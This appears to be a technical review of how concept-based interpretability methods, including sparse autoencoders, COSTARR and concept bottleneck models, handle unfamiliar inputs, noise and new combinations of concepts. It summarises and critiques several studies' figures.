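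Suppose the weights for "zebra" are (2, 0, 0). The activations (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both produce a logit of 6, because the zero weight removes the 4. COSTARR is a familiarity score that restores the suppressed number. It uses both the features F and their products with the weights, H = F ⊙ W, where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. For a new input, the calculation is as follows:

1. Find the class m with the largest logit, and rescale that logit to a value λ between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest logits from correctly classified training images.
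2. Join F and H for class m into one long vector C.
3. Compare C with μ, the average of the same vector over the training images that the network correctly assigned to class m. The similarity is ½(1 + cos(C, μ)), where cos is the cosine similarity.
4. Multiply the similarity by λ.

If the average zebra has the activation (3, 0, 0), then μ = (3, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0). The input with the novel content has C = (3, 0, 4, 6, 0, 0), and its similarity is 0.93 instead of 1. Using H alone would give 1 for both inputs.

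Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet, with four collections of unfamiliar images. On NINCO, a collection built to exclude ImageNet's classes, ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 81.6% with COSTARR and 72.9% with the largest logit. Hiera-H, a newer network, had 90.7% and 78.6%. When the researchers chose the threshold on separate data, COSTARR also had the highest accuracy for all five networks on all four collections.

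Only some of these gains come from restoring suppressed features. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions of the similarity that used only F or only H, using a score that combines correct classification of known images with rejection of unknown ones. For Hiera-H on NINCO, H alone scored 80.7%, F alone 80.9% and the full method 81.2%, compared with 78.4% for PostMax, the previous leading method. Most of the improvement there seems to come from comparing an input with its class average. For ResNet-50, H alone scored 36.5% and F alone 68.1%, but these versions also used the similarity to choose the class, so poor classification may explain part of the gap.

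COSTARR can only restore features that the network computes, so content that activates no feature is still missing. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature has a substantial weight for at least one known class, so COSTARR recovers an unexpected pattern of features that are useful for known classes.

If the hypothesis holds, CRAFT and SAEs can still detect the 4, because they start from the activation, before the class weights suppress anything. TCAV instead measures the effect on a class score, so a concept that lies entirely along the third direction has a derivative of zero for "zebra", however strongly the input contains it.

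### Comparing the explanation with the input

A method could detect content missing from the activation by comparing the network's explanation with the input. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) does this with B-cos networks, whose layers respond most strongly when an input points in the same direction as their weights. For a given input x, such a network reduces to a single linear transformation, and its weights, θ(x), are the explanation. They have the same dimensions as the input and can be displayed as an image. The novelty score is 1 − cos(θ(x), x), so it rises as the explanation accounts for less of the input.

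One method adds a novelty score to a familiarity-based anomaly score, which is the sum of the distances from the input's activation to the two nearest training activations. In one test, rockets were the normal class and aeroplanes were among the anomalies. The network gave the two similar activations, so the distances alone missed many aeroplanes, and the novelty score helped catch more of them. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, the combined score raised detection performance from 0.78 to 0.91. With trucks and pickup trucks, performance stayed at 0.83.

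Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, but they chose each threshold knowing which inputs were anomalies. Their method improved average AUROC modestly over eight datasets, from 93.8% for the best earlier method to a reported 95.3%. However, the eight results the paper lists for the new method average 94.6%.

Only part of this work compares the explanation with the pixels, an approach that suits visible defects such as a scratch on a manufactured part. For new kinds of object, Sivaprasad and Fritz start the comparison at a later layer, and for the most similar kinds, at the second-to-last layer. Anything that earlier layers have discarded then cannot count as novel. But if the comparison started from the pixels, the score would also count background as unexplained, even though a good classifier should ignore much of an ordinary photograph.

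### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fix the underlying problem. Feature-based methods measure whether an activation is far from the training activations, and logit-based methods measure whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn the difference.

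A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their activations almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, since the network had never needed to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as novel with an AUROC of 53.7%, where chance is 50%. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

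Larger networks also fail in this way. Methods based on the logits of ImageNet-trained networks performed close to chance on images labelled "striped" from Textures, a collection of surface patterns. Across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images, the highest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. Familiar images can also make a network uncertain, as happens with ImageNet photographs that contain several classes. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only around 60%.

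To estimate how much of the error no detector could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar activations, much as Garrepalli did. The remaining error, which they call irreducible, exceeded 5% even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model trained on images from across the internet. As with Garrepalli's oracle, a more flexible classifier might do better, so the figure is an estimate.

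Much of the avoidable error came from directions in activation space that didn't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier had a similar limit. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown" classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like the known class of porcupines.

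Some of the reported failures may have other causes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of the images in Textures overlap with ImageNet's classes, so accepting those images as familiar could be correct. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. How a network was trained also matters. Across 56 versions of ResNet-50 and 21 detectors, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that average detection first improved and then declined as accuracy on familiar images rose. None of this accounts for the overlap between cats and dogs, which Li and colleagues produced with classes they chose themselves.

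### How far the argument applies to concept inventories

The problem of overlapping activations also applies here. If a dog and a cat produce the same activation, an inventory with an entry for cats' ears will report cats' ears for the dog. An SAE with a million entries would have the same limitation as one with a hundred.

An even spread of concept scores is poor evidence of a missing concept, just as uncertainty between classes is poor evidence of an unfamiliar input. An image may score similarly on many concepts because it contains many familiar things, and something novel may produce one dominant concept because it resembles that concept.

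Li and colleagues want detectors to identify distribution shift, which is not quite the right test for an inventory. A perfect detector would accept a photograph of a fence if fences were common in the training images, even if the inventory had no entry for them. It would also flag a photograph of a road in a country absent from the training images, even though the road needs no new entry.

How much the overlap matters also depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer studying a network's errors may want to see "ski pants" for a spacesuit if the network processes the two alike. But a doctor using the explanation to check what is in a scan needs to know that something is unfamiliar. Work on the inventory cannot remove the overlap, so the doctor needs a different model or a separate check on the input. Li and colleagues and the proponents of the familiarity hypothesis both find that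 training on more varied classes helps.

### Rangoli and microscopy images

In the dogs and cats example, novel content shares a single familiar representation. Ponde and colleagues found a different pattern with rangoli and microscopy images. They collected 100 images of each, plus 100 each of cats, dogs and cars, and recorded the activations just before the final layer of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller ImageNet classifier.

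For each group they averaged the activations and divided the result by its sum, so that its numbers add up to 1. They call this average pattern Q a blueprint. They rescaled each image's activation in the same way to obtain P, and compared the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k) / (Q(k) + ε)),

where k runs over the numbers in the activation and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. The divergence is close to zero when the patterns match. If the blueprint is (0.5, 0.5), an image with the pattern (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Because of the rescaling, (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8) count as the same pattern. The measure therefore ignores the overall weakness of activations that the familiarity hypothesis emphasises, and any difference it finds is a difference in pattern.

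Images of cats, dogs and cars each stayed close to their own blueprint. Rangoli and microscopy images diverged substantially more from theirs, so images of the same unfamiliar kind produced less consistent patterns.

The classifiers' labels were also spread across many classes. The most common label covered only 15% of the microscopy images with ResNet-50 and 12% with MobileNetV2. For rangoli, the figures were 22% and 14%. The five most common labels together covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89% to 99% of the cats, dogs and cars. Ponde and colleagues merged cat breeds, dog breeds and car types into broader groups, which may explain part of this gap.

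It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from unfamiliarity. Rangoli designs differ greatly in colour and shape, and a familiar but equally varied class might give similar results, but the study did not test one. The divergence also rose for known content in a new setting. Turkish roads were further from a blueprint of Indian roads than new images of Indian roads were, but standing and sleeping cats were about equally close to a blueprint of sleeping cats. A high divergence can therefore indicate either a missing concept or a change of appearance.

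Ponde and colleagues note that, despite the scattered labels, the networks may still extract useful features from the images but organise them less consistently. One rangoli might activate features for circles and another features for petals. Concept explanations of the two would then probably differ, and each could be partly right, although the study did not compute any. Training a classifier to separate rangoli activations from those of other images, as in the oracle experiments, would test more directly whether the networks represent what rangoli have in common.

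The study's experiments with language models have a similar gap. Ponde and colleagues divided the average cosine distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. Sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare had ratios of 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT-large. Hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election had a ratio of 1.01 in both models. An average over thousands of numbers can hide a difference confined to a few of them, and Ponde and colleagues accept that a classifier might still separate the tweets. A single concept vector could therefore exist for a distinction that these distances do not show.

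## What experiments find when inputs are noise, unseen classes or new combinations

Most studies of how concept methods respond to noise, unseen classes and new combinations of known concepts use SAEs. Noise is the easiest case to judge because any concept a method reports for it is wrong.

### Concepts found in noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave CLIP 1.3 million images in which every colour value was random. They recorded the 768-number activations at each of the 12 layers that process images. They then trained a separate SAE with 49,152 entries for each layer, using only activations from these random images.

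To find out what the entries stood for, they then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and the SAEs. For a random sample of entries, they collected the 16 photographs that activated each entry most strongly. They turned these photographs' labels into vectors with CLIP's text component, and counted an entry as pure if the average cosine similarity between its label vectors was at least 0.75.

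A large share of the entries passed this test. One entry in layer 11 responded to sharks, and others in layer 12 responded to elephants and jack-o'-lanterns. Entries in the early layers were simpler, and some suit noise fairly well, such as one that responded to repetitive textures like those of a dishrag.

Suresh and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether an entry could change CLIP's answer. They took 32 photographs that did not activate the entry and added various multiples of its concept vector to the photographs' activations. The entry passed only if CLIP's top label switched to the entry's most common label for all 32 photographs. Far fewer entries passed, mainly in the early and middle layers.

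Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network that CLIP and most language models use, impose meaningful concepts on meaningless inputs. But their experiment trained the SAEs on noise and used photographs only to label what they had learned, so it did not explain any noise image. The result shows that some directions in which CLIP's responses to noise vary also distinguish real objects. It doesn't show how strongly a noise image activates "shark", or whether CLIP then treats the image as a shark.

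### Whether the concepts come from the model or the SAE

The SAEs had received only noise, so any link between their vectors and sharks must come from CLIP. The steering test also supports this, because an arbitrary vector would be unlikely to push 32 different photographs towards the one label its entry predicts.

The purity test is weaker evidence. Any direction in activation space ranks the photographs, and CLIP gives similar photographs similar activations, so the top 16 for a random direction might also have related labels. Suresh and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which makes the 0.75 threshold hard to interpret.

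A different study suggests that random directions would do badly. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that respond to almost every ImageNet class within one broader category, such as whales. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE vectors and only 6 among the same number of random vectors. However, their SAEs were trained on photographs, their model was DINOv2 instead of CLIP, and matching a whole category is harder than finding 16 related photographs.

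The concepts found also depend on the SAE. Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on noise activations, starting each set from a different random initialization, and compared samples of the concepts they found. In the first three layers, 35% of the concepts found by either SAE appeared in both. The overlap fell to 14% in layers 5 and 6 and rose to 25% in deeper layers.

They interpret the dip as a sign that CLIP explores a wider range of concepts in its middle layers. But both SAEs had the same model and the same kind of input, so the disagreement must arise when the SAEs are trained. A wider range of possible concepts in CLIP could make this more likely, but so could a layer that is hard for an SAE to fit. Measuring the overlap between two SAEs trained on photographs would help distinguish these explanations.

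A more direct test would be to take a noise image that activates "shark", remove that component from the image's activation and check whether CLIP's answer changes. If it does, CLIP uses the component, and the "shark" entry describes something real about the model even though the image contains no shark. If it doesn't, the name may reflect the SAE more than CLIP.

### Shuffled images and text

Suresh and colleagues also trained SAEs on ordinary images and text, then gave them scrambled inputs. They cut images into square patches and rearranged them, and shuffled text in blocks of 1 to 30 words. They then counted the entries with a score above zero.

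For images, the largest change was in layer 6, where the average count rose by 4%, from 966 to 1,004, when the patches were 28 pixels wide. No other layer gained more than eight entries. The counts themselves are a bigger problem, because a list of about a thousand concepts is of little use as an explanation. In 11 of the 12 layers, an ordinary image activated more entries than the activation has dimensions, so these SAEs were hardly sparse.

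The results for text are much clearer. They come from Pythia-160m, a small language model whose SAEs had 24,576 entries. In layer 9, ordinary text activated 68 entries on average. Shuffling blocks of 30 words raised this to 71, blocks of six words to 91, and single words to 149. In layer 11, shuffling single words raised the count from 32 to 86. The count hardly changed in the first three layers, perhaps because those layers mostly process words one at a time.

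The extra entries could come from the model or from the SAE. Suresh and colleagues call the effect "conceptual wandering", which suggests that the model represents concepts absent from the input. But the SAE learned to reconstruct activations from ordinary text, so it may need more entries to approximate an unusual activation, just as the larger inventory in the earlier example used hedge and gravel to reproduce a direction it lacked. Training another SAE on shuffled text would help to distinguish these explanations. If that SAE needed only 68 entries for the same activations, the growth would come mostly from the mismatch between the original inventory and the input.

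Some of the extra concepts may be correct. Without context, "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution, so a model can correctly represent both meanings. Suresh and colleagues did not check whether the extra concepts fit the words, so it is unclear from the count alone which ones are errors.

### Predicting hallucinations from concepts

If scrambled inputs activate more concepts, unusual concept patterns might indicate errors in a model's output. Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a language model, to summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content that the article does not support. The researchers tried to predict this score from the article alone, using a linear regression on each SAE entry's highest activation in the text.

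Concepts from layer 11 gave the best predictions, explaining 27% of the variation in hallucination scores for articles outside the training set. They also predicted whether a summary scored above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Concepts from layer 18 did no better than chance.

The signal was weaker on other tasks. The best AUROC was 71% for TriviaQA (factual questions), about 60% for free-form answers to TruthfulQA (questions that test common misconceptions), and 54% for CoQA (questions about a passage). For images, the number of active entries in layer 6 predicted with an AUROC of 65% whether CLIP would misclassify a photograph. The AUROC fell to 61% on shuffled images, although CLIP made more mistakes on them.

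These results do not show that wrong concepts cause hallucinations. The articles were ordinary text, and the regression did not separate concepts that fitted an article from concepts that did not. Article length could also explain part of the result, because a long article gives each entry more chances to reach a high score and may be harder to summarise.

To test causation, Suresh and colleagues set the ten most predictive concepts in layer 11 to zero and generated the summaries again. In the quarter of summaries with the most hallucination, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. But almost any change to the model is likely to improve the average of the worst cases, because it has little room to get worse. The paper reports no control that suppresses ten random concepts, which would show how much of the fall came from the chosen ones.

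### Concept agreement on unfamiliar images

Karmacharya and colleagues come closer to testing what a user would see. They used SAEs with 2,048 entries on four layers of a vision transformer. They then showed GPT-5.5 each test image with the names of the three most active concepts in each layer, and asked which names could apply to the image.

The test used 200 familiar images from 40 ImageNet classes, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. Concept agreement was higher for the familiar images than for either unfamiliar group. The gap was larger in later layers, where the concepts tend to be more abstract. This is the most direct evidence that unfamiliar images receive less accurate concept names.

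Because the judge is lenient, the test probably understates how many names are wrong. Leniency may also help some layers more than others, because a name for a colour or a grid pattern can apply to pictures of almost anything, unlike a name for a kind of animal. The smaller gap in early layers could therefore come partly from vaguer names. Karmacharya and colleagues do not report agreement for randomly chosen concepts, which would show how many names GPT-5.5 accepts by default.

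They also used an even more lenient measure, which counted a layer as correct if at least one of its three concepts fitted the image. If each concept had a 50% chance of fitting, independently of the others, 87.5% of layers would count as correct.

The concepts assigned to familiar images mostly matched, but some were wrong, so a single wrong concept is not a reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. An error may arise because the model misread the image, the SAE activated an unsuitable entry, or the entry had a poor label. GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, and a label that was too narrow could count as wrong even if the entry had responded appropriately.

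Agreement is lower under covariate shift even though the inventory should have suitable entries for most of these images, which show ImageNet's own classes as artworks, in unusual lighting or with added blur and noise. Wrong names can therefore appear even when no concept is missing, and adding entries would then be the wrong remedy.

The semantic-shift group is harder to interpret because it combines eight collections of very different images, including photographs of plants and animals, handwritten digits and medical images of COVID-19 patients. An average over all of them cannot show whether the names are worse for digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, or for unfamiliar animals, where a plausible wrong name is more likely to mislead someone.

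### Leaving one class out of the inventory

In the agreement test, both the model and the SAEs had learned from ImageNet, so an unfamiliar image was new to both. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a class that was new only to some of the SAEs. They used DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They trained some SAEs on all ten classes and others on nine, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish. DINOv3 stayed the same, and its activations separated tench from the other classes almost perfectly.

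When the training data included tench, a single entry in a Top-K SAE identified the fish with an F1 of 0.98. When the training data left tench out, no entry was dedicated to it, but the best combination of entries still reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. About 94% of the images that the ReLU combination selected were tench, but it missed 39% of the tench images.

The inventory therefore covered part of a class that was not used to build it. But Zhang and colleagues found the right combination by using labelled images of tench, and a user with an image of an unknown fish has no such labels. The user would see only the names of individual entries, which come from the other nine classes, such as chain saws. Some of these names might fit, for example if an entry responds to shiny surfaces, but the experiment did not examine them.

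Leaving out tench had little effect on the other nine classes, changing the error in identifying them by between −0.009 and +0.012. A developer who tests the inventory only on known classes would therefore not notice that one is missing.

Tench was also an easy case, since it is the most distinct of the ten classes in DINOv3's activations. The inventory lost information even about familiar classes. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations reached an F1 of about 0.998 on Imagenette, compared with 0.897 for the best Top-K combinations and 0.752 for the best ReLU ones. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which had more help from the labels and was scored on its own training data, but it suggests that an SAE can fail to make a concept accessible even when the activations contain it.

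In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether combinations of entries stay inactive on inputs that belong to no known class. They generated artificial activations with realistic lengths and angles to the average activation but otherwise random directions, and kept only those outside the convex hull of the real data. When these points made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions of the selected combinations. In a similar test on sentences from Yelp reviews, 0.6% did.

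An SAE could still activate on a real novel object despite these low figures. Zhang and colleagues chose the combinations using other artificial points of the same kind, so the selection favoured entries that exclude such points. A random direction in 768-dimensional space also has little in common with any real object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction may be easier to exclude than an unfamiliar object that resembles a known one.

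Excluding the artificial points also made it harder to recognise known classes. As these points received more weight in the selection, the error on Imagenette's real images rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs. On Yelp, it rose only from 0.170 to 0.178.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring three things separately: how well the entries exclude unfamiliar inputs, how well they still identify known concepts, and how much of a new concept they cover. These goals can conflict. An SAE with no active entries on a tench excludes it perfectly but gives no way to describe it. An SAE that covers most of the fish with entries for other concepts is more useful for building a new concept, but it may show users several misleading names in the meantime.

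### New combinations of known concepts

If every red-billed bird in the training photographs also has black wings, a concept vector that mixes the two features would identify all of these birds correctly but fail on a red-billed bird with white wings. The inventory in principle contains every concept needed to describe that bird, but the method has learned the wrong vector for red bills.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this problem using artificial activations with known concepts. They generated random concept vectors, then built each activation by adding up a few of them, each scaled by a strength between 0 and 1. There were always more concepts than numbers in an activation. In one typical setting, each activation had 47 numbers and combined 10 of 100 concepts.

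The smallest example has three concepts, with two active at a time. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, which is the only pair in the test data. In the larger experiments, concept 1 appears with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in testing.

The withheld combinations expose a weakness in the way SAEs calculate scores. An SAE's encoder computes all of them in one pass, with weights that stay fixed after training. Sparse coding instead solves a new problem for each activation y:

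minimise ½‖y − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The columns of D are the concept vectors, h contains the scores, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. λ sets the strength of the penalty on that sum, which keeps the scores small and the list of concepts short. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, starts with every score at zero. At each step it adjusts all the scores to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any that would cross zero to exactly zero. It also carries over some momentum from the previous step. The scores settle within a few hundred steps. A concept can enter the list early and drop out once another concept accounts for the same part of the activation.

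For example, take two concept vectors of length 1 whose inner product is 0.6, and an activation that is twice the first vector. Its inner products with the two vectors are 2 and 1.2, so a method that relied on them would report both concepts. With λ = 0.1, the solution to the problem above is 1.9 for the first concept and 0 for the second, because almost nothing is left of the activation after subtracting 1.9 times the first vector.

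A trained encoder can learn to correct for such overlaps. But when there are more concepts than numbers in the activation, one fixed set of weights cannot do so for every combination, and training favours the combinations that occur in the data. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's scores and the solution a method like FISTA would find. The name refers to the way an encoder spreads the computation over its training instead of solving the problem afresh for each input.

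Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true concept vectors and trained a simple classifier to predict from the scores whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. Its accuracy on the withheld combinations was about 97%, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. New combinations are therefore not too hard in themselves, at least in artificial data.

Because the true vectors are unknown in practice, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a version that learns them by alternating between solving for the scores with FISTA and updating the vectors. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear classifier applied directly to the activations. Concept activation vectors come from the same kind of classifier and can fail in the same way if the examples of a concept always contain a second concept. SAE scores had no consistent advantage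 over the raw activations.

### Whether the vectors or the encoder cause the errors

An SAE could fail on new combinations because its encoder computes the wrong scores or because its concept vectors are wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the vectors that each SAE had learned and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They measured the average correlation between the scores and their best-matching true concepts, which is 1 when recovery is perfect.

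The SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing their encoder with FISTA made little difference. FISTA scored between about 0.75 and 0.95 when the vectors were also learned with FISTA. Because the same algorithm succeeds with good vectors and fails with those of the SAEs, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the SAEs' low scores to the vectors they learned.

With 5,000 concepts, the learned vectors pointed in largely the wrong directions, with a cosine similarity to the true ones of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The table shows how this affected explanations when 10 concepts were truly active. JumpReLU is a type of SAE that learns a separate threshold for each entry.

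| SAE | Concepts reported | Share that were truly active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.5% |
| Top-K | about 10 | 3% |

The Top-K SAE returned the right number of concepts, ten, but on average fewer than one of them was correct.

However, the evidence that the vectors are at fault is weaker at small scale. With 100 concepts, the Top-K SAE's vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored 0.87 on new combinations with these vectors. In another experiment with 100 concepts, the Top-K SAE's own scores levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45. If these results are comparable, the encoder was the main problem at that scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also report in an appendix that replacing the encoder consistently improved results across different numbers of concepts, especially on new combinations. This is hard to reconcile with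 their statement that replacing it did not help.

Poor vectors also cause errors on familiar combinations. With 10,000 concepts, the version of FISTA that learns its own vectors scored only about 0.3, but it did almost as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones. SAEs did noticeably worse on new ones. Better vectors would therefore improve explanations in general, while the extra drop in score on new combinations seems specific to SAEs.

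More data did not solve the problem for SAEs. With 100 concepts, the FISTA version improved from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and Top-K SAEs barely improved even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real models. Random vectors are a clean test case, but concepts in a real network may be related in ways that make them easier or harder to separate. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real activations from Gemma-2-2B on eight text-classification tasks. Classifiers that used FISTA scores were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for Top-K SAE scores and 95.6% for raw activations. But these tasks contained no withheld combinations, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of real concepts in text.

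### Known objects that look different

One study seems to conflict with these findings. Olson and colleagues report that SAE features generalise better than the original embeddings, which are the final activations that an image model produces to describe an image. They trained SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, then trained linear classifiers on either the embeddings or the SAE scores. They tested the classifiers on four collections that show ImageNet classes in other forms: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches (Sketch), photographs chosen for being hard to classify (A), and artistic renditions (R). The table gives the accuracy in per cent, and the last row averages the four collections.

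| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE | ResNet | ResNet with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketch | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| A | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| R | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Average | 67.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 29.4 |

The SAE improved accuracy in 5 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gain was 3.6 percentage points, for DINOv2 on the hard photographs, but DINOv2 also lost almost 9 points on artistic renditions. On average, accuracy fell slightly for DINOv2 and CLIP and by 3 points for the ResNet. Olson and colleagues say that more tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original embeddings. The results suggest that SAE scores keep most of the information needed to recognise familiar objects in the two more general models,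 DINOv2 and CLIP, but not that using these scores generally improves accuracy.

The study also differs from the others in what it tests. All four collections contain known classes, so no concept is missing, and the researchers did not withhold any combinations or check the names of the concepts. A classifier can learn that an entry labeled "teddy bear" predicts dogs. It could then classify a painting of a dog correctly while the explanation names a teddy bear. This may be why SAE scores can remain useful under covariate shift even though Karmacharya and colleagues found that concept names become less accurate. However, the two studies used different models and SAEs.

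## When the model must answer through its named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from its named concepts, so a missing concept can make the answer worse as well as the explanation. With CRAFT, TCAV and SAEs, a wrong concept name affects only the explanation, because these methods analyze a network without changing how it computes its answer.

### One unfamiliar input, step by step

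A bottleneck might have two concepts, stripes and grass, and two possible answers, "zebra" and "meadow". Suppose an input produces the activation (0, 0, 4), which contains only novel content.

The model first predicts each concept. For the tilted stripes vector (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the earlier example, the stripes score is 2.4. The sigmoid function, which turns any score into a probability, converts this to 92%. The grass score is the second number minus 3, or −3, which gives a probability of 5%.

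The final classifier receives only the two concept probabilities, 0.92 for stripes and 0.05 for grass. If it multiplies each by 5 to score "zebra" and "meadow" respectively, softmax gives "zebra" a probability of 99%.

The error occurs during concept prediction, when novel content raises the stripes score. The final classifier cannot correct it, because a striped object with the activation (3, 0, 0) also scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and produces the same list. The explanation "Zebra, because of stripes" is therefore right about the computation but wrong about the input.

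In many bottleneck models, a person can overwrite a wrong concept and let the model recompute its answer. Researchers call this a concept intervention. If someone sets both stripes and grass to zero, the model gives each answer 50%. This removes the false concept, but the person has no way to enter what the object really is.

### Three failures under shift

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) formalises three ways a deployed bottleneck can fail. Its models take activations from a foundation model such as CLIP, a large network trained on broad data. Each concept's score is the inner product of these activations with the concept's vector, and a linear classifier turns the scores into an answer.

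One remedy, CONDA, adjusts the bottleneck while the model is in use and leaves the foundation model unchanged. It has no correct labels for the new inputs, so it estimates them with two classifiers that do not use the concepts. One compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" (zero-shot classification), and the other is a linear classifier trained on the original data. CONDA uses the label from the more confident classifier.

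Blur or noise can change an image's concept scores even though the concepts in the image should stay the same. CONDA addresses this by moving the concept vectors. For each input, it computes D_intra, the Mahalanobis distance from the input's concept scores to the training scores of its guessed class, and D_inter, the average distance to the other classes. It then minimises log(D_intra / D_inter), with a penalty for moving the vectors far from where they started.

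The final classifier may no longer fit because the concepts in the images have changed while the classes stayed the same. In the Waterbirds dataset, the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the test images swap the backgrounds. A classifier that relies on "water" to identify water birds then gives wrong answers, even if the model detects water perfectly. CONDA corrects for this by retraining the classifier's weights on the guessed labels.

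If the concept set is incomplete, no final classifier would work, because the concepts omit something the task needs. Choi and colleagues define a set as complete if some classifier gives the same distribution of answers before and after the shift. A classifier that always gives the same answer would satisfy this definition as written, so the definition also needs to require accurate answers. CONDA adds new concept vectors, usually five, with their own classifier weights. It trains them to match the guessed labels and penalises overlap with the existing vectors.

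The table gives the average accuracy per class (%) for a post-hoc bottleneck, which developers build on top of a finished model. The last column gives the accuracy of zero-shot classification without a bottleneck.

| Dataset and shift | Original data | Shifted data | Shifted, with CONDA | Shifted, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 92.6 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 66.0 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 51.9 |
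| Waterbirds, swapped backgrounds | 97.8 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Metashift, cats and dogs in new settings | 97.9 | 84.5 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from another hospital | 89.1 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 84.6 |

The gain of almost 29 percentage points on Waterbirds is less impressive given that random guessing would give 50% on this two-class task and CONDA only brings the bottleneck back to the accuracy the foundation model achieves without one. The guessed labels limit CONDA's accuracy, since the same procedure reached 95.4% with the correct labels.

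Adapting to bad guesses can also lower a model's accuracy. One bottleneck, whose concept vectors were optimised for accuracy, scored 89.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images before adaptation, more than the classifiers that supplied its labels, and 85.1% afterwards. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the Metashift images, adjusting the concept vectors and retraining the classifier reduced the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

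The remedies mostly helped with the problems they were meant to fix. Moving the concept vectors helped most with corrupted images, where it did better alone than all three steps together. Retraining the final classifier helped most when backgrounds changed. Adding new concept vectors, the only remedy for a missing concept, helped little. It raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.6% on Metashift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on images with three kinds of noise. Accuracy on the worst class rose more, by 1.6 and 1.9 points.

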